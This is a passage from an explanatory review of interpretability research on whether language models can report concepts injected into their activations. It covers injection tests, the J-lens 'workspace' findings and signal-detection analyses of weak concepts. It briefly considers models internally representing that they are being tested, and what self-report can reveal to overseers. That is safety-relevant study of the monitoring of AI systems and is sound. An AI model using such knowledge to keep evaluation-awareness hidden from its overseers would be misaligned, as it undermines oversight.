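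Greater uncertainty can't be the whole explanation for every model. If the gap only shrinks toward zero, the probability of "yes" can't rise above one half, but in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* Gemma 3 27B detected the easier half of its concepts on 66% of trials. The post's results for reversed questions were also irregular. When Qwen 14B was asked whether a trial was a control trial, an injection made it more likely to say yes, which neither introspection nor growing uncertainty would predict.

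Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of a general bias in the two much larger models they tested. An injection rarely changed the answer to a question whose answer was obviously no. The main exception was the question of whether Qwen had a special interest in fruits. Qwen said yes on 22.7% of trials, perhaps for the same reason that it guessed apples. Lederman and Mahowald also used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" inside the model, which avoids the problem with counting answers. On the factual questions, injections mostly favoured "no".

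A bias appeared when they kept the wording of the injection test and changed only the claim. On 29% of trials with an injection at layer 30 and the highest strength they used, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands. On 16.3%, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, a claim it had always rejected without an injection. At the layers where they ran these controls, Qwen detected real injections more often than it agreed with either claim. A readiness to agree with strange claims could therefore explain a sizeable part of the detections, but probably not all of them.

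In another control, Lederman and Mahowald showed Qwen a conversation with a second model and asked whether that model had received a thought, which Qwen couldn't know. At many layers, Qwen said yes under injection about as often as when the question was about its own state. At some early layers it said yes much more often about itself, and an earlier version of the paper treated this gap as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in that reading after they made the prompts about Qwen's own state as long as those about the other model and got similarly low rates. Much of the gap seems to have come from prompt length. When they shortened the prompt about the other model, Qwen's yes rate rose sharply, though it often stayed below the rate for its own state.

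The clearest evidence that some models do more than lean toward "yes" comes from the same small Llama that showed the bias. Hahami and colleagues gave it ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A bias toward "yes" wouldn't help the model pick the right sentence or tell which of two injections was stronger, which it could also do. The ability disappeared for injections beyond about layer 8. The vectors had a fixed length and activations usually grow from layer to layer, so later injections probably made up a smaller share of the activations. They also had fewer layers left in which to affect the answer.

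A model can succeed at this task without identifying the concept. The question states that one sentence contains an injection, so the model doesn't have to detect whether anything unusual has happened. The result therefore fits well with the milder sceptical position that the disturbance affects the model's answer in a usable way but its content may not.

### Asking about a different concept

In most of these experiments, a correct name could mean either that the model detected the injected concept or only that the active vector made it produce the name. The concept-mismatch test in *Introspection or entropy?* avoids this ambiguity by supplying the name in the question. The model is told that it may have received a thought about oceans and must answer yes or no. The injected vector is the one for "oceans" on some trials, and on others it is the vector for one of the five least similar concepts,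 such as "masquerades".

A model with access to the content should be more likely to say yes when the question asks about the concept in its activations. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the 14 models. This result is hard for the access view to explain, because the model only has to recognise a concept that the question names, and in this respect the test is easier than Lindsey's. If a model can't tell whether the concept is oceans or masquerades when asked directly, there is little reason to trust the names it produces unprompted.

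One of the *Latent Introspection* researchers objected in a comment on the post that the injection stayed on while the model answered. An active vector adds a lot of noise to the scores for "YES" and "NO", which could hide a small preference for the matching concept. The test also covered seven layers and five strengths, and averaging over all of these settings might hide a real difference that appears in only a few good ones.

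Lindsey's prefill experiment similarly required Claude to compare a word in the text with an earlier internal state, and there the matching concept did affect the result. But Lindsey tested larger models and injected the concept only at earlier tokens. Finding out which of these two differences explains the contrasting results would require a mismatch test with the injection switched off before the question.

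### Injected concepts and manipulated text

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept for the sake of argument that models detect injections accurately, and ask what they detect. In Lindsey's design, every trial with altered activations is also an unusual trial. A model that notices only that something is odd will score as well as one that notices the alteration.

To separate the two, they added trials in which they manipulated the prompt and left the activations alone. For example, they told the model that it was obsessed with sushi and that everything it said must relate to sushi. In the two-way version of the test, the model could answer only that it had received an injected thought or that it hadn't. In the three-way version, it could also answer that its prompt had been manipulated.

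The table gives the percentage of trials on which each model reported an injected thought.

| Model | Possible answers | Nothing done | Concept injected | Text manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Two | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three | 17.2% | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Three | 11.7% | 40.2% | 17.3% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often for manipulated text as for a real injection. But the two-way test was hardly fair here, because the manipulated text was an attempt to put a thought into the model, and the only other answer was that nobody had tried to. The three-way test had an accurate answer for every kind of trial, and Llama 8B still reported injections about equally often for manipulated text and real injections.

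The larger Llama is a less clear case. After a real injection, it reported an injection on 40.2% of trials and manipulated text on 37.6%, which Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel count as a failure to distinguish the two. But it reported an injection on only 17.3% of trials with manipulated text, so its answers depended somewhat on which manipulation had occurred. When it reported either manipulation, it chose the injection 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after manipulated text. Its ability to tell them apart was weak and varied greatly between concepts.

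Being wrong about the source of a state also differs from having no access to it. A person can smell smoke without knowing whether it comes from the kitchen or the street. Likewise, a model might represent that sushi dominates its processing but be wrong about what caused this. The percentages show only which kind of trial the model chose, not whether it could identify the concept. For someone looking for worrying content in a model, the concept would matter much more than its source.

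Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel set a higher standard for introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent its state as its own and not merely respond to it. They contrast this with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length passes some threshold. Such a rule could be very accurate without monitoring anything in the sense they mean. They acknowledge that passing the three-way test wouldn't be enough to meet this standard.

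### Why a weak concept may leave nothing to notice

Such a rule might catch strong injections well enough for practical purposes, but it would be nearly useless for minority concepts. Suppose activations vary evenly over 5,120 dimensions, the ideal case in which a probe easily finds a concept with a 1% share. Their lengths then have a standard deviation of about 1% of the average length. Adding a perpendicular vector with a 1% share increases the length by only 0.5%, or half a standard deviation.

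With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the rule would catch this concept on about 0.5% of trials, while a probe would almost never miss it. At a share of 6%, the rule would catch the concept about half the time. For a weak vector, the change in the activation's length grows with the square of the vector's length, so halving the vector quarters the change. Real activations vary much more in length than in this ideal case, which would make the rule even worse. A model may have better ways to notice a disturbance, but without information about direction it loses much of the evidence that makes weak concepts detectable.

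The difficulty is greater for concepts that arise in ordinary processing. If a model infers from the wording of a request that someone is testing it, its representation of a test comes from the same text as the rest of the activation and is consistent with it. On the disturbance account, even a strong representation of this kind would create no disturbance for the model to detect. Reports would depend on how unusual the whole activation is, so the concept's share would be a poor predictor of whether the model reports it. A high detection rate for injected concepts would therefore be weak evidence that models can report natural ones.

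The bias account also predicts that models won't report weak concepts, but for a different reason. The reporting threshold would depend mainly on how strongly the question favoured "no". The small Llama started with "NO" ahead by 3.96, and even the strongest injection in the detection test didn't close that gap on average. A researcher could lower the threshold by rewording the question, but the model would then presumably agree to other claims more often too.

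The access view predicts that as an injection gets weaker, the reports the model still makes will mostly name the right concept. If the model detects only a disturbance and relies on the injected vector to supply the word, a growing proportion of those reports should name "apple" or some other default.

A model may name a natural concept correctly by inferring it from the text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues in which researchers sorted sentences into two groups based on the model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. In one version, simple classifiers given only the input embeddings matched or outperformed the model. In another, the researchers used an arbitrary direction in the activations, obtained by training a probe on shuffled labels, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would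 get by always choosing the more common label.

The failure on arbitrary directions isn't strong evidence against access, because a model with access to its meaningful concepts could still be unable to learn a meaningless one from examples. The success of the input classifiers is a more serious problem, because a model that reports that a conversation seems to be a test may have inferred this from the conversation itself. To show access to a natural minority concept, researchers would need one that the model represents but that nobody could infer from the text.

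## The view that reportability depends on where a concept is represented

On a third view, a model can put some parts of its activations into words and not others, so where a concept is represented matters more than how much of the activation it makes up. The other two views treat an activation as a whole that the model either can or can't read. The main source for the third view is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), in which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argue that Claude models have a small set of representations that they can report, hold in mind on request and reason with, alongside much more processing that they can't report. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position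 on whether the models experience anything.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects the logit lens by first translating a middle-layer activation into the coordinates of the last layer. To obtain the translation, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a tiny change to the activation at one token would change the final activation at that token and at later ones. The result is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. They average it over many pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts that resemble ordinary training text:

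$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{s \ge t}\; \frac{\partial x^{L}_{s}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}$$

Here $x^{\ell}_{t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $x^{L}_{s}$ is the final activation at the same token or a later one. The J-lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$, then normalises it and applies the unembedding matrix $W_U, as in the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is therefore a direction for one token, called a J-lens vector. In a single prompt, a direction might promote "bread" for reasons specific to that prompt. Averaging over prompts keeps the directions that generally make the model more likely to say the word, immediately or later.

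*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two lenses on a small 34-layer Gemma model given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared among the top words only after layer 26, while with the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24.

### J-space and its share of the activations

The vocabulary contains more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. J-space is narrower because it contains only combinations of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. An algorithm searches for the combination in J-space closest to a given activation. That combination is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder is outside J-space.

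The limit of 25 is based on a test in which the researchers added J-lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median activation reached that point at about 25 vectors. In roughly the first third of the model, the number was near zero. The paper leaves open whether those layers hold nothing the model could say or the J-lens can't read them.

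At that size, J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions did. *J-Space* points out that a share of variance isn't a share of information or of the model's dimensions, so the figure doesn't support some readers' conclusion that a model can report 10% of its thoughts. Outlier dimensions could also make the figure look small, as they do for any concept's share.

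The share was similar for concept vectors, which the researchers made with Lindsey's "Tell me about" method. The best 16 J-lens vectors captured a median of 6–7% of each concept vector's variance, so the J-space part was about a quarter as long as the whole vector. Some of this could be chance, because a search over a large vocabulary will always find a few directions that fit. With 100,000 random directions in 5,120 dimensions, the best 16 would capture between 4% and 5% of an unrelated vector's variance. The effects of changing each part are therefore more important evidence than its share of the variance.

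### Which part of a concept vector the model reports

In the simplest experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the J-lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the activation's component along "Soccer" with an equal one along "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This result alone is unsurprising because they had selected J-lens vectors for their effect on what the model says.

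They then split ordinary concept vectors into a J-space part and a remainder, rescaled the two parts to the same length, and repeated the swap with each. Swapping the J-space parts put the new word among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders. Even that 5% seems to have depended on J-space, because the effect fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values in every layer.

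Rescaling makes the two parts comparable but artificial, because in a real concept vector the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part. A second experiment, based on Lindsey's injection test, partly addresses this by trying a range of strengths. The remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength the J-space part needed.

In that experiment, the researchers injected the vector only at the tokens of the user's question and wrote the start of the reply themselves, including a claim to have detected a thought. The experiment therefore tests whether the model can identify the injected concept, not whether it can detect an injection. Without an injection, the model's most likely guess was "elephant", a word that already ranked high in the J-lens while the model was reading the question. Qwen's tendency to guess "apple" might have a similar cause, though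 nobody seems to have checked.

When the researchers injected the J-lens vector for "lightning", the model named lightning where the reply called for a word, but not earlier. Across 100 concepts, it named the injected one in more than half of trials. The researchers also identified the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that best copied J-lens vectors from one token to another. Switching these off cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads didn't reduce it. These heads therefore provide one route by which a concept injected during the question can reach the answer after the injection has stopped.

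### Deliberate control and multi-step reasoning

J-space would have little to do with thought if it contained only words the model was about to say, so Gurnee and colleagues asked models to hold something in mind while copying an unrelated sentence about a crooked painting. When models were told to concentrate on citrus fruits, the J-lens showed "orange" partway through the word "crookedly". When they were told to evaluate 3² − 2, the readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven" in successively later layers. The target concept almost never appeared without an instruction. It appeared more often when models were told to ignore it, and most often when they were told to think about it.

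Multi-step questions provide stronger evidence that the model uses this content. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

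The researchers also split representations of the unspoken step, which they had derived from activations without the J-lens. About 10–15% of the variance in these representations lay in J-space. The table compares the results for 90 two-step questions with those for naming an item.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers | Answer to a two-step question changed as expected |
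|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part outside J-space affected reasoning much more than it affected naming. Most of its effect on reasoning also depended on J-space, which suggests that later layers can convert some content from outside J-space into a form the model can use.

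### What survives when J-space is suppressed

Other tasks rely much less on J-space. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that didn't name its language, and the researchers replaced the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell when a French sentence had been inserted. The same pattern held across eight passages.

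Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed J-space more broadly by removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors from the activation at each token, over a band of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. Suppression over the widest band reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance barely fell on sentiment classification, multiple-choice exam questions and finding answers in a text. On translation, summarising, recalling trivia and writing sonnets, it fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Suppression reduced performance on maths problems much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then stored the intermediate results.

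The researchers describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the impaired ones as flexible. They admit they can't predict which group a new task will fall into, so for now the distinction mostly describes the results.

### Why a larger concept might go unreported

On this view, a concept's overall share of an activation is a poor predictor of whether the model will report it. Suppose the concept vector for "secrecy" makes up 10% of an activation's squared length and, like a typical concept vector, has 6.5% of its own squared length in J-space. Its reportable part is only 0.65% of the activation. If the J-lens vector for "volcanoes" makes up 1% of the same activation, all of that 1% is in J-space. The model might therefore report volcanoes, even though a probe would find secrecy more easily. Such differences could help explain why Claude missed some injected concepts at strengths that were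 sufficient for others.

Strength still matters within J-space. The researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question. Of 192 swaps, 76 produced the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The failures were concentrated among concepts whose J-lens vector had a low cosine with the activation before the swap.

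A question can also bring information into J-space that would otherwise have stayed outside. When a model wraps text at a regular width, it must keep some count of the characters in each line. While Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing such a text, the J-lens showed essentially no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't affect the line breaks. When a question asked for the line length, numbers appeared in the J-lens while the model read the text, and the same swap changed one answer from 46 to 65.

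This makes self-report look more promising than it does from the 10% figure alone, because the model may be able to retrieve a concept once someone asks about it. But the question about line length named the property to look for, and a general question about unusual thoughts gives much less guidance. The paper also doesn't explain what determines which content enters J-space.

A concept's presence in J-space doesn't guarantee that the model will report it either. When the researchers started Sonnet 4.5's reply for it, choosing an option it had earlier rejected, the J-lens showed a strong "BUT" immediately afterwards. In 88% of these cases, the model argued for the option anyway. Nobody had asked it about misgivings, so this shows only that it doesn't volunteer everything in J-space.

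### An independent test on Llama-3.3-70B

An independent experimenter repeated the split on Llama-3.3-70B, fitting a J-lens at layer 53 and dividing concept vectors into parts inside and outside the lens's strongest directions. The experimenter injected each part at the same length and compared the model's own reports with those of a natural language autoencoder, an activation reader that Anthropic had released for that model.

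The experimenter first counted the 200 strongest directions as inside. With six concepts, the model was slightly more likely to answer yes when asked about an injection if it received the inside part. With 16 concepts, the result reversed, and the model named the concept about half the time from the outside part and never from the inside part. The experimenter then tried other boundaries. With 2,000 directions, the model named the concept 80% of the time from the inside part and never from the outside part, which still held about 70% of the vector's squared length. The activation reader named the concept every time from either part.

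The result gives some support to the location view, but the experimenter chose the boundary because it separated the two parts most cleanly, and did not report testing it on concepts that weren't used to choose it. The experimenter also switched partway through from measuring the probability of "yes" to counting correct names, because random directions inside the boundary had made the model more likely to say "yes" than real concepts did.

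The boundary also differs from the one in Anthropic's paper, which combines a few J-lens vectors selected for each concept. Here it is a fixed block of 2,000 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. Concept vectors have 30% of their squared length in this block, only modestly above the 24% expected for a random vector. The 200-direction boundary captured 6.1%, close to Anthropic's 6–7%, but the result was reversed at that boundary.

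The activation reader had better controls. It named no concept when the experimenter injected random vectors or nothing. When the experimenter injected a concept at a strength that made it only a minor part of the activation, the reader named it 46% of the time.

To test whether the model reports whichever concept is strongest, the experimenter joined the outside part of one concept to the inside part of another, using pairs such as loneliness and justice. In 12 trials with six pairs, the model named a concept only three times, each time the one that supplied the inside part. The activation reader named both concepts every time. If the model were equally likely to name either concept, it would name the inside one all three times in one case out of eight, so this is only weak evidence that the model can report a smaller part in the right place over a larger one.

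In neutral text, the outside part raised the log-probability of the concept word by an average of at least 13.7, which multiplies the probability by almost a million. Yet the model never named the concept in the same set of 32 trials. This fits poorly with the sceptical account in which the active vector supplies the name, though a very unlikely word can remain unlikely after such an increase. The increase also fits poorly with the claim that the outside part contains nothing the model is disposed to say. The J-lens is an average of small linear effects, so it may miss ways in which a strong injection promotes a word.

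### Is the result built into the definition?

The link between J-space and verbal report is partly circular. The J-lens selects directions because they make the model more likely to produce particular words, so the J-space part of a "bread" vector should make the model more likely to produce "bread". Lederman and Mahowald's account, in which the injected vector biases the text toward the concept, would predict much the same result in the naming experiments. It explains the two-step results less well, because a bias toward the word "ant" doesn't explain why the model answers 6.

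The outside experts Anthropic invited to comment also accept that the findings go beyond the definition. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, differ mainly over how closely J-space resembles the workspace in global workspace theory. The collection includes an essay by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

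Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the work a landmark. Their main reservation about J-space's function is that evidence for sudden, all-or-nothing entry into it is incomplete. They also doubt that it holds 25 separate concepts, since several J-lens vectors may describe facets of one idea.

In a separate essay, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long agree that some representations are privileged but aren't convinced that these form a unified system. Some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, through unrelated mechanisms. They add that J-lens vectors could have unusually wide effects because the method is designed to find influential directions.

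Their other concern matters more for minority concepts. The J-lens has one direction for each token, but many concepts have no single-token name. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two words. If the model has a real workspace that contains a direction for such a concept, the J-lens would wrongly place part of that direction outside that workspace. A low J-space share is therefore weak evidence that a model can't report a concept, especially an abstract one.

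### Preferences that move to earlier layers

Position can also mean depth in the network. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a model may be unable to report information that first appears in a later layer than the mechanisms that would turn it into words. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found evidence of this in models they had trained to have particular preferences.

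Researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character had random preferences over five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The training examples included the right choice but not the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices.

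After 1,000 training steps, the preferences inferred from the model's choices correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but its self-reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although the model had received no training on self-reports. When the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later version lost its preferences five to six layers earlier than the first version did. The preferences had apparently moved toward the start of the 64-layer network.

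A further experiment suggests that the move causes the improvement. Qwen3-14B didn't learn to report its preferences accurately when Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 of its layers. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest.

They also trained 32 pairs of models with accurate and inaccurate self-reports and estimated which layers mattered for each task. In the accurate models, both choosing and reporting relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. The inaccurate models seem to have stored their preferences in layers too late for reporting to use them. The researchers acknowledge that this is a hypothesis, and the measure separates the two groups only on average.

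The study fits the view that position matters, but it didn't measure J-space. Both layers fall within the middle band where Gurnee and colleagues found a workspace in Claude, about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. If Qwen is organised similarly, entering that band can't fully explain the improvement in reports. The preferences were also lasting changes to the model's weights, not concepts with a measured share of one activation. Still, the first version reported its preferences poorly even though they were strong enough to guide its choices well, so greater strength alone is unlikely to explain the later improvement.

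## How reports change as a concept gets weaker

On all three views, a model should report a concept less often as the concept gets weaker, but the views differ on whether reports should decline gradually, stop below a threshold or depend mainly on something other than strength. Counting reports at several strengths isn't enough to show which view is right, because the count also depends on how much evidence it takes for the model to answer yes.

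### Weak evidence or a cautious reporter

The distinction between sensitivity and criterion comes from signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception. The theory assumes that every trial gives the reporter some amount of evidence, which varies at random, and that the reporter says yes whenever the amount exceeds a fixed cutoff. An injection raises the average amount. The sensitivity $d'$ measures that rise in standard deviations. The criterion, which also depends on the detection rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$, is

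$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

and measures how far the cutoff lies from the midpoint between the average evidence with and without an injection. It is zero for an unbiased reporter and positive for a cautious one.

Suppose a model detects 20% of injections and raises false alarms on 1% of control trials. Then $z(0.20) = -0.84$ and $z(0.01) = -2.33$, so its sensitivity $d'$ is about 1.48 and its criterion $c$ is about 1.58. With the same sensitivity and an unbiased criterion of zero, the model would detect about 77% of injections and raise false alarms on about 23% of control trials. It would therefore detect about 57 of the 80 injections it now misses in every 100.

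Claude Opus 4.1's results in Lindsey's study look similar, but they don't allow an exact estimate of its sensitivity, because it raised no false alarms in 100 control trials and $z(0)$ is infinite. That many trials can't reliably distinguish a true false-alarm rate of 3% from one of 0.1%, and its $d'$ would be about 1.0 at the higher rate and about 2.2 at the lower one.

The table extends the example to other strengths. Like the earlier estimates for Claude, it assumes that $d'$ is proportional to strength and that the cutoff does not change.

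| Strength, relative to the example | $d'$ | Detections with a strict cutoff | Detections with a lenient cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 0 | 1% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 3% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 6% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.48 | 20% | 77% |
| 2 | 2.97 | 74% | 99% |
| 3 | 4.45 | 98% | nearly 100% |

With the strict cutoff, detections fall from 74% to 6% when the strength drops to a quarter, even though the evidence falls only in proportion to the strength. The lenient cutoff still produces yes reports about twice as often as it would with no injection. An experimenter who ran 50 trials with the strict cutoff at the lower strength would get about three detections on average, and might wrongly conclude that the concept had fallen below some internal threshold.

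In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found evidence that language models have a criterion separate from their sensitivity. They studied a different kind of decision, asking 44 open models whether it would be wise to use a particular tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Within a family of models, sensitivity generally rose with size. The criterion depended much more on the particular model, and was positive for one release of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model but negative for another. Of the 21 models whose criterion the researchers could estimate well, 18 were too reluctant to say yes.

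Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, and found that for four models this reluctance was mostly a preference for the word "No". They could also shift a model's criterion by adding a vector to its activations. An injected concept is also an added vector, so it may shift the criterion too. If it does, a $d'$ based on false alarms from trials without an injection would include that shift in its measure of sensitivity.

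### Comparing strengths instead of saying yes or no

Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to decide which of two injections was stronger, a task where a bias toward "yes" can't help. They picked two sentences from a list of 100 and injected the same concept vector into both at different strengths, for example 7 in one and 3 in the other. They told the model that one sentence contained a stronger injected thought, and it had to complete the answer with "1" or "2".

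They then swapped the strengths and asked again, so that a bias toward choosing sentence 1 would not raise the model's accuracy. They also corrected for its preference between the two numbers when there was no injection. The best accuracy was 83%, for strengths of 3 and 7 at layer 3, compared with 50% by chance. For injections at layers 15 to 30, accuracy averaged 47%, no better than guessing.

Choosing correctly between two alternatives 83% of the time corresponds to a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1.35. With that sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, a model would say "yes" on only about 16% of the trials where the concept is present. The same model could therefore do well when it has to choose, yet usually answer "no" when asked whether it notices anything.

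Accuracy was higher for strengths of 3 and 7 than for 3 and 5, which the researchers take as a sign of graded sensitivity. But the difference in strength can't be the only factor, because accuracy at layer 3 was only 73% for strengths of 2 and 6, which differ by the same amount as 3 and 7 and have a larger ratio. This could be because the effect of an injection grows faster than its strength, which would make weak concepts even harder to detect than their strength suggests. However, two results at one layer are weak evidence for this explanation.

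An injection can also weaken after it enters the model. Hahami and colleagues found that the added component shrank roughly exponentially over the following layers, while the model needed many layers to turn the injection into an answer. In a five-option version of their sentence-finding task, they injected a vector at layer 2 and used the logit lens to read the model's developing answer, which was correct 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. A concept that looks strong where researchers add it may be much weaker by the time the model settles on a reply.

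Given a few examples, some larger models can also label the strength of a single injection. Researchers tested five open-weight models with conversations in which each user turn contained a phrase such as "On the low-medium-high scale, this is" and an injected concept. They filled in the correct label as the model's reply. After several examples, the model had to label the strength of an injected concept that the examples hadn't included.

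Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B learned to do this almost perfectly. Even at strengths that hadn't appeared in the examples, their answers moved from "low" through "medium" to "high" as the injection got stronger. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did less well, and two OLMo models did worse still. The researchers scaled each injection to the length of the activation and to the largest strength at which the model could still do simple arithmetic, so "high" meant a similar degree of interference for every concept.

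These models evidently have graded information about an injection that a yes-or-no question doesn't capture. But a model could use the scale correctly by detecting only the size of the disturbance, without identifying the concept that caused it. The scale also had no label for "nothing", so the test doesn't show how weak an injection can get before the model can't distinguish it from an ordinary input. Giving a model labelled examples of a natural concept's strength would require first measuring that strength some other way.

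### Five hundred concepts at one strength

Strength explains little of how reports differ between concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, made up of Lindsey's 50 words and 450 more from 20 categories. Every concept was injected in 100 trials, at the layer and strength where the model had most often both detected an injection and named it correctly.

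Gemma detected the injection on 38.2% of trials on average, but it detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 of them never. The concepts it detected easily tended to be concrete, vivid and distinctive, such as garlic (100%), chocolate (99%) and trees (97%). The concepts it never detected included abstract ones such as irony, karma and skepticism, but also pillows, silk and mirrors.

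Claude Opus 4.1 had done best with abstract nouns, so concepts that are easy for one model may not be easy for another. Performance also varied by concept when the model didn't have to describe anything. In another test, Gemma 4 31B had to double its answer to a sum whenever it detected a particular emotion. It was nearly perfect with anger but did much worse with fear and disgust.

Chance can't explain the gap between silk and garlic, and the ranking of concepts stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed the trial number in the prompt. However, announcing "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to report falsely that it had detected apples. A detail unconnected to the model's internal state can apparently cause a false report, and the researchers measured the zero false-alarm rate only for trials numbered 1 to 10.

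Some concepts that Gemma failed to report still affected what it wrote. With "mirrors" injected, it wrote that it detected nothing and then mentioned the limits of self-perception. With "irony", it compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke. With "silk", the researchers saw no trace of the concept in the reply, so some missed concepts may have had little effect on the text.

On the access view, a model that rarely detects a concept should still name it correctly when it does, whereas on the disturbance view it should fall back on a default word. For concepts that Gemma seldom detected, it named the right one in 46.9% of its detections, compared with 66.1% for concepts it detected at least 90% of the time. The lower figure is still much higher than it would be if Gemma almost always gave a default word. However, the comparison is between different concepts injected at the same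 strength, and the injected vector may itself have produced some of the correct names.

### What makes a concept easy to detect

Differences in the length of the concept vectors explain little of why some concepts were detected more often than others. The injection multiplied each vector by four without first making their lengths equal, but length had only a weak negative correlation with detection (−0.15), with longer vectors doing slightly worse. This means that a concept's direction matters far more than the ordinary differences in length. It doesn't mean that strength is unimportant, because the lengths typically varied by only about a fifth.

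To find out which directions help detection, the researchers subtracted the average vector of the hard concepts from the average vector of the easy ones. A concept vector's projection onto the resulting direction accounted for 31% of the variation in detection rates. Predictions from the whole vector accounted for 44%, and predictions from the activity of 4,500 features in later layers accounted for 62%.

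The logit lens associates one end of this direction with words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and the other with "confused" and "ambiguous". Prompts about code and concrete objects produce activations toward the factual end, and prompts about abstract ideas or the model's own identity toward the other end. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* proposes that factual, concrete content stands out more when researchers inject it into a conversation where it doesn't belong.

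Another possible explanation involves the criterion. When the researchers added this direction to the activations while the model answered ordinary prompts, its replies became more assertive and less cautious. "Garlic" might therefore be easy to detect partly because its vector makes Gemma more likely to claim things. To control for this, researchers could compare how often "garlic" and "silk" lead the model to say yes to unrelated questions.

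Assertiveness is probably not the whole explanation. When the researchers took an easy concept and replaced its component along this direction with one from a hard concept, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept that component and replaced the rest of the vector, detection fell almost as far, to 44.4%. They also injected the difference between two concept vectors, then its reverse. Both triggered detection for 23.3% of pairs of easy concepts, which could not happen if detection depended on a single direction.

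If the location view is right, concepts close to a word the model can say might be easier to report. The researchers measured how strongly each vector would promote the concept's own name if it passed straight to the unembedding. This measure correlated only modestly with detection (0.37), and turning the hard vectors toward the nearest word directions didn't help. These results are a weak test of the location view, because the measure resembles the logit lens more than the Jacobian lens, and the main evidence for J-space comes from models naming a concept rather than noticing an injection.

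Because of these differences, no single reporting threshold fits all concepts. Suppose again that $d'$ is proportional to strength and that the false-alarm rate is 1%. If the model detects a concept on 97% of trials at a strength of 4, it would detect that concept on 50% of trials at a strength of about 2.2. For a concept it detects on only 9% of trials at a strength of 4, reaching 50% would take a strength of about 9.4. If both concepts make up small shares of the activation and their vectors are equally long, the harder one needs about 18 times as large a share to reach 50%. It might never reach 50% in practice, because an injection that strong could garble the reply. A claim that a model can report any concept above, say, 5% of its activation would therefore be unreliable even if it held for the average concept.

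### Whether concepts become reportable suddenly

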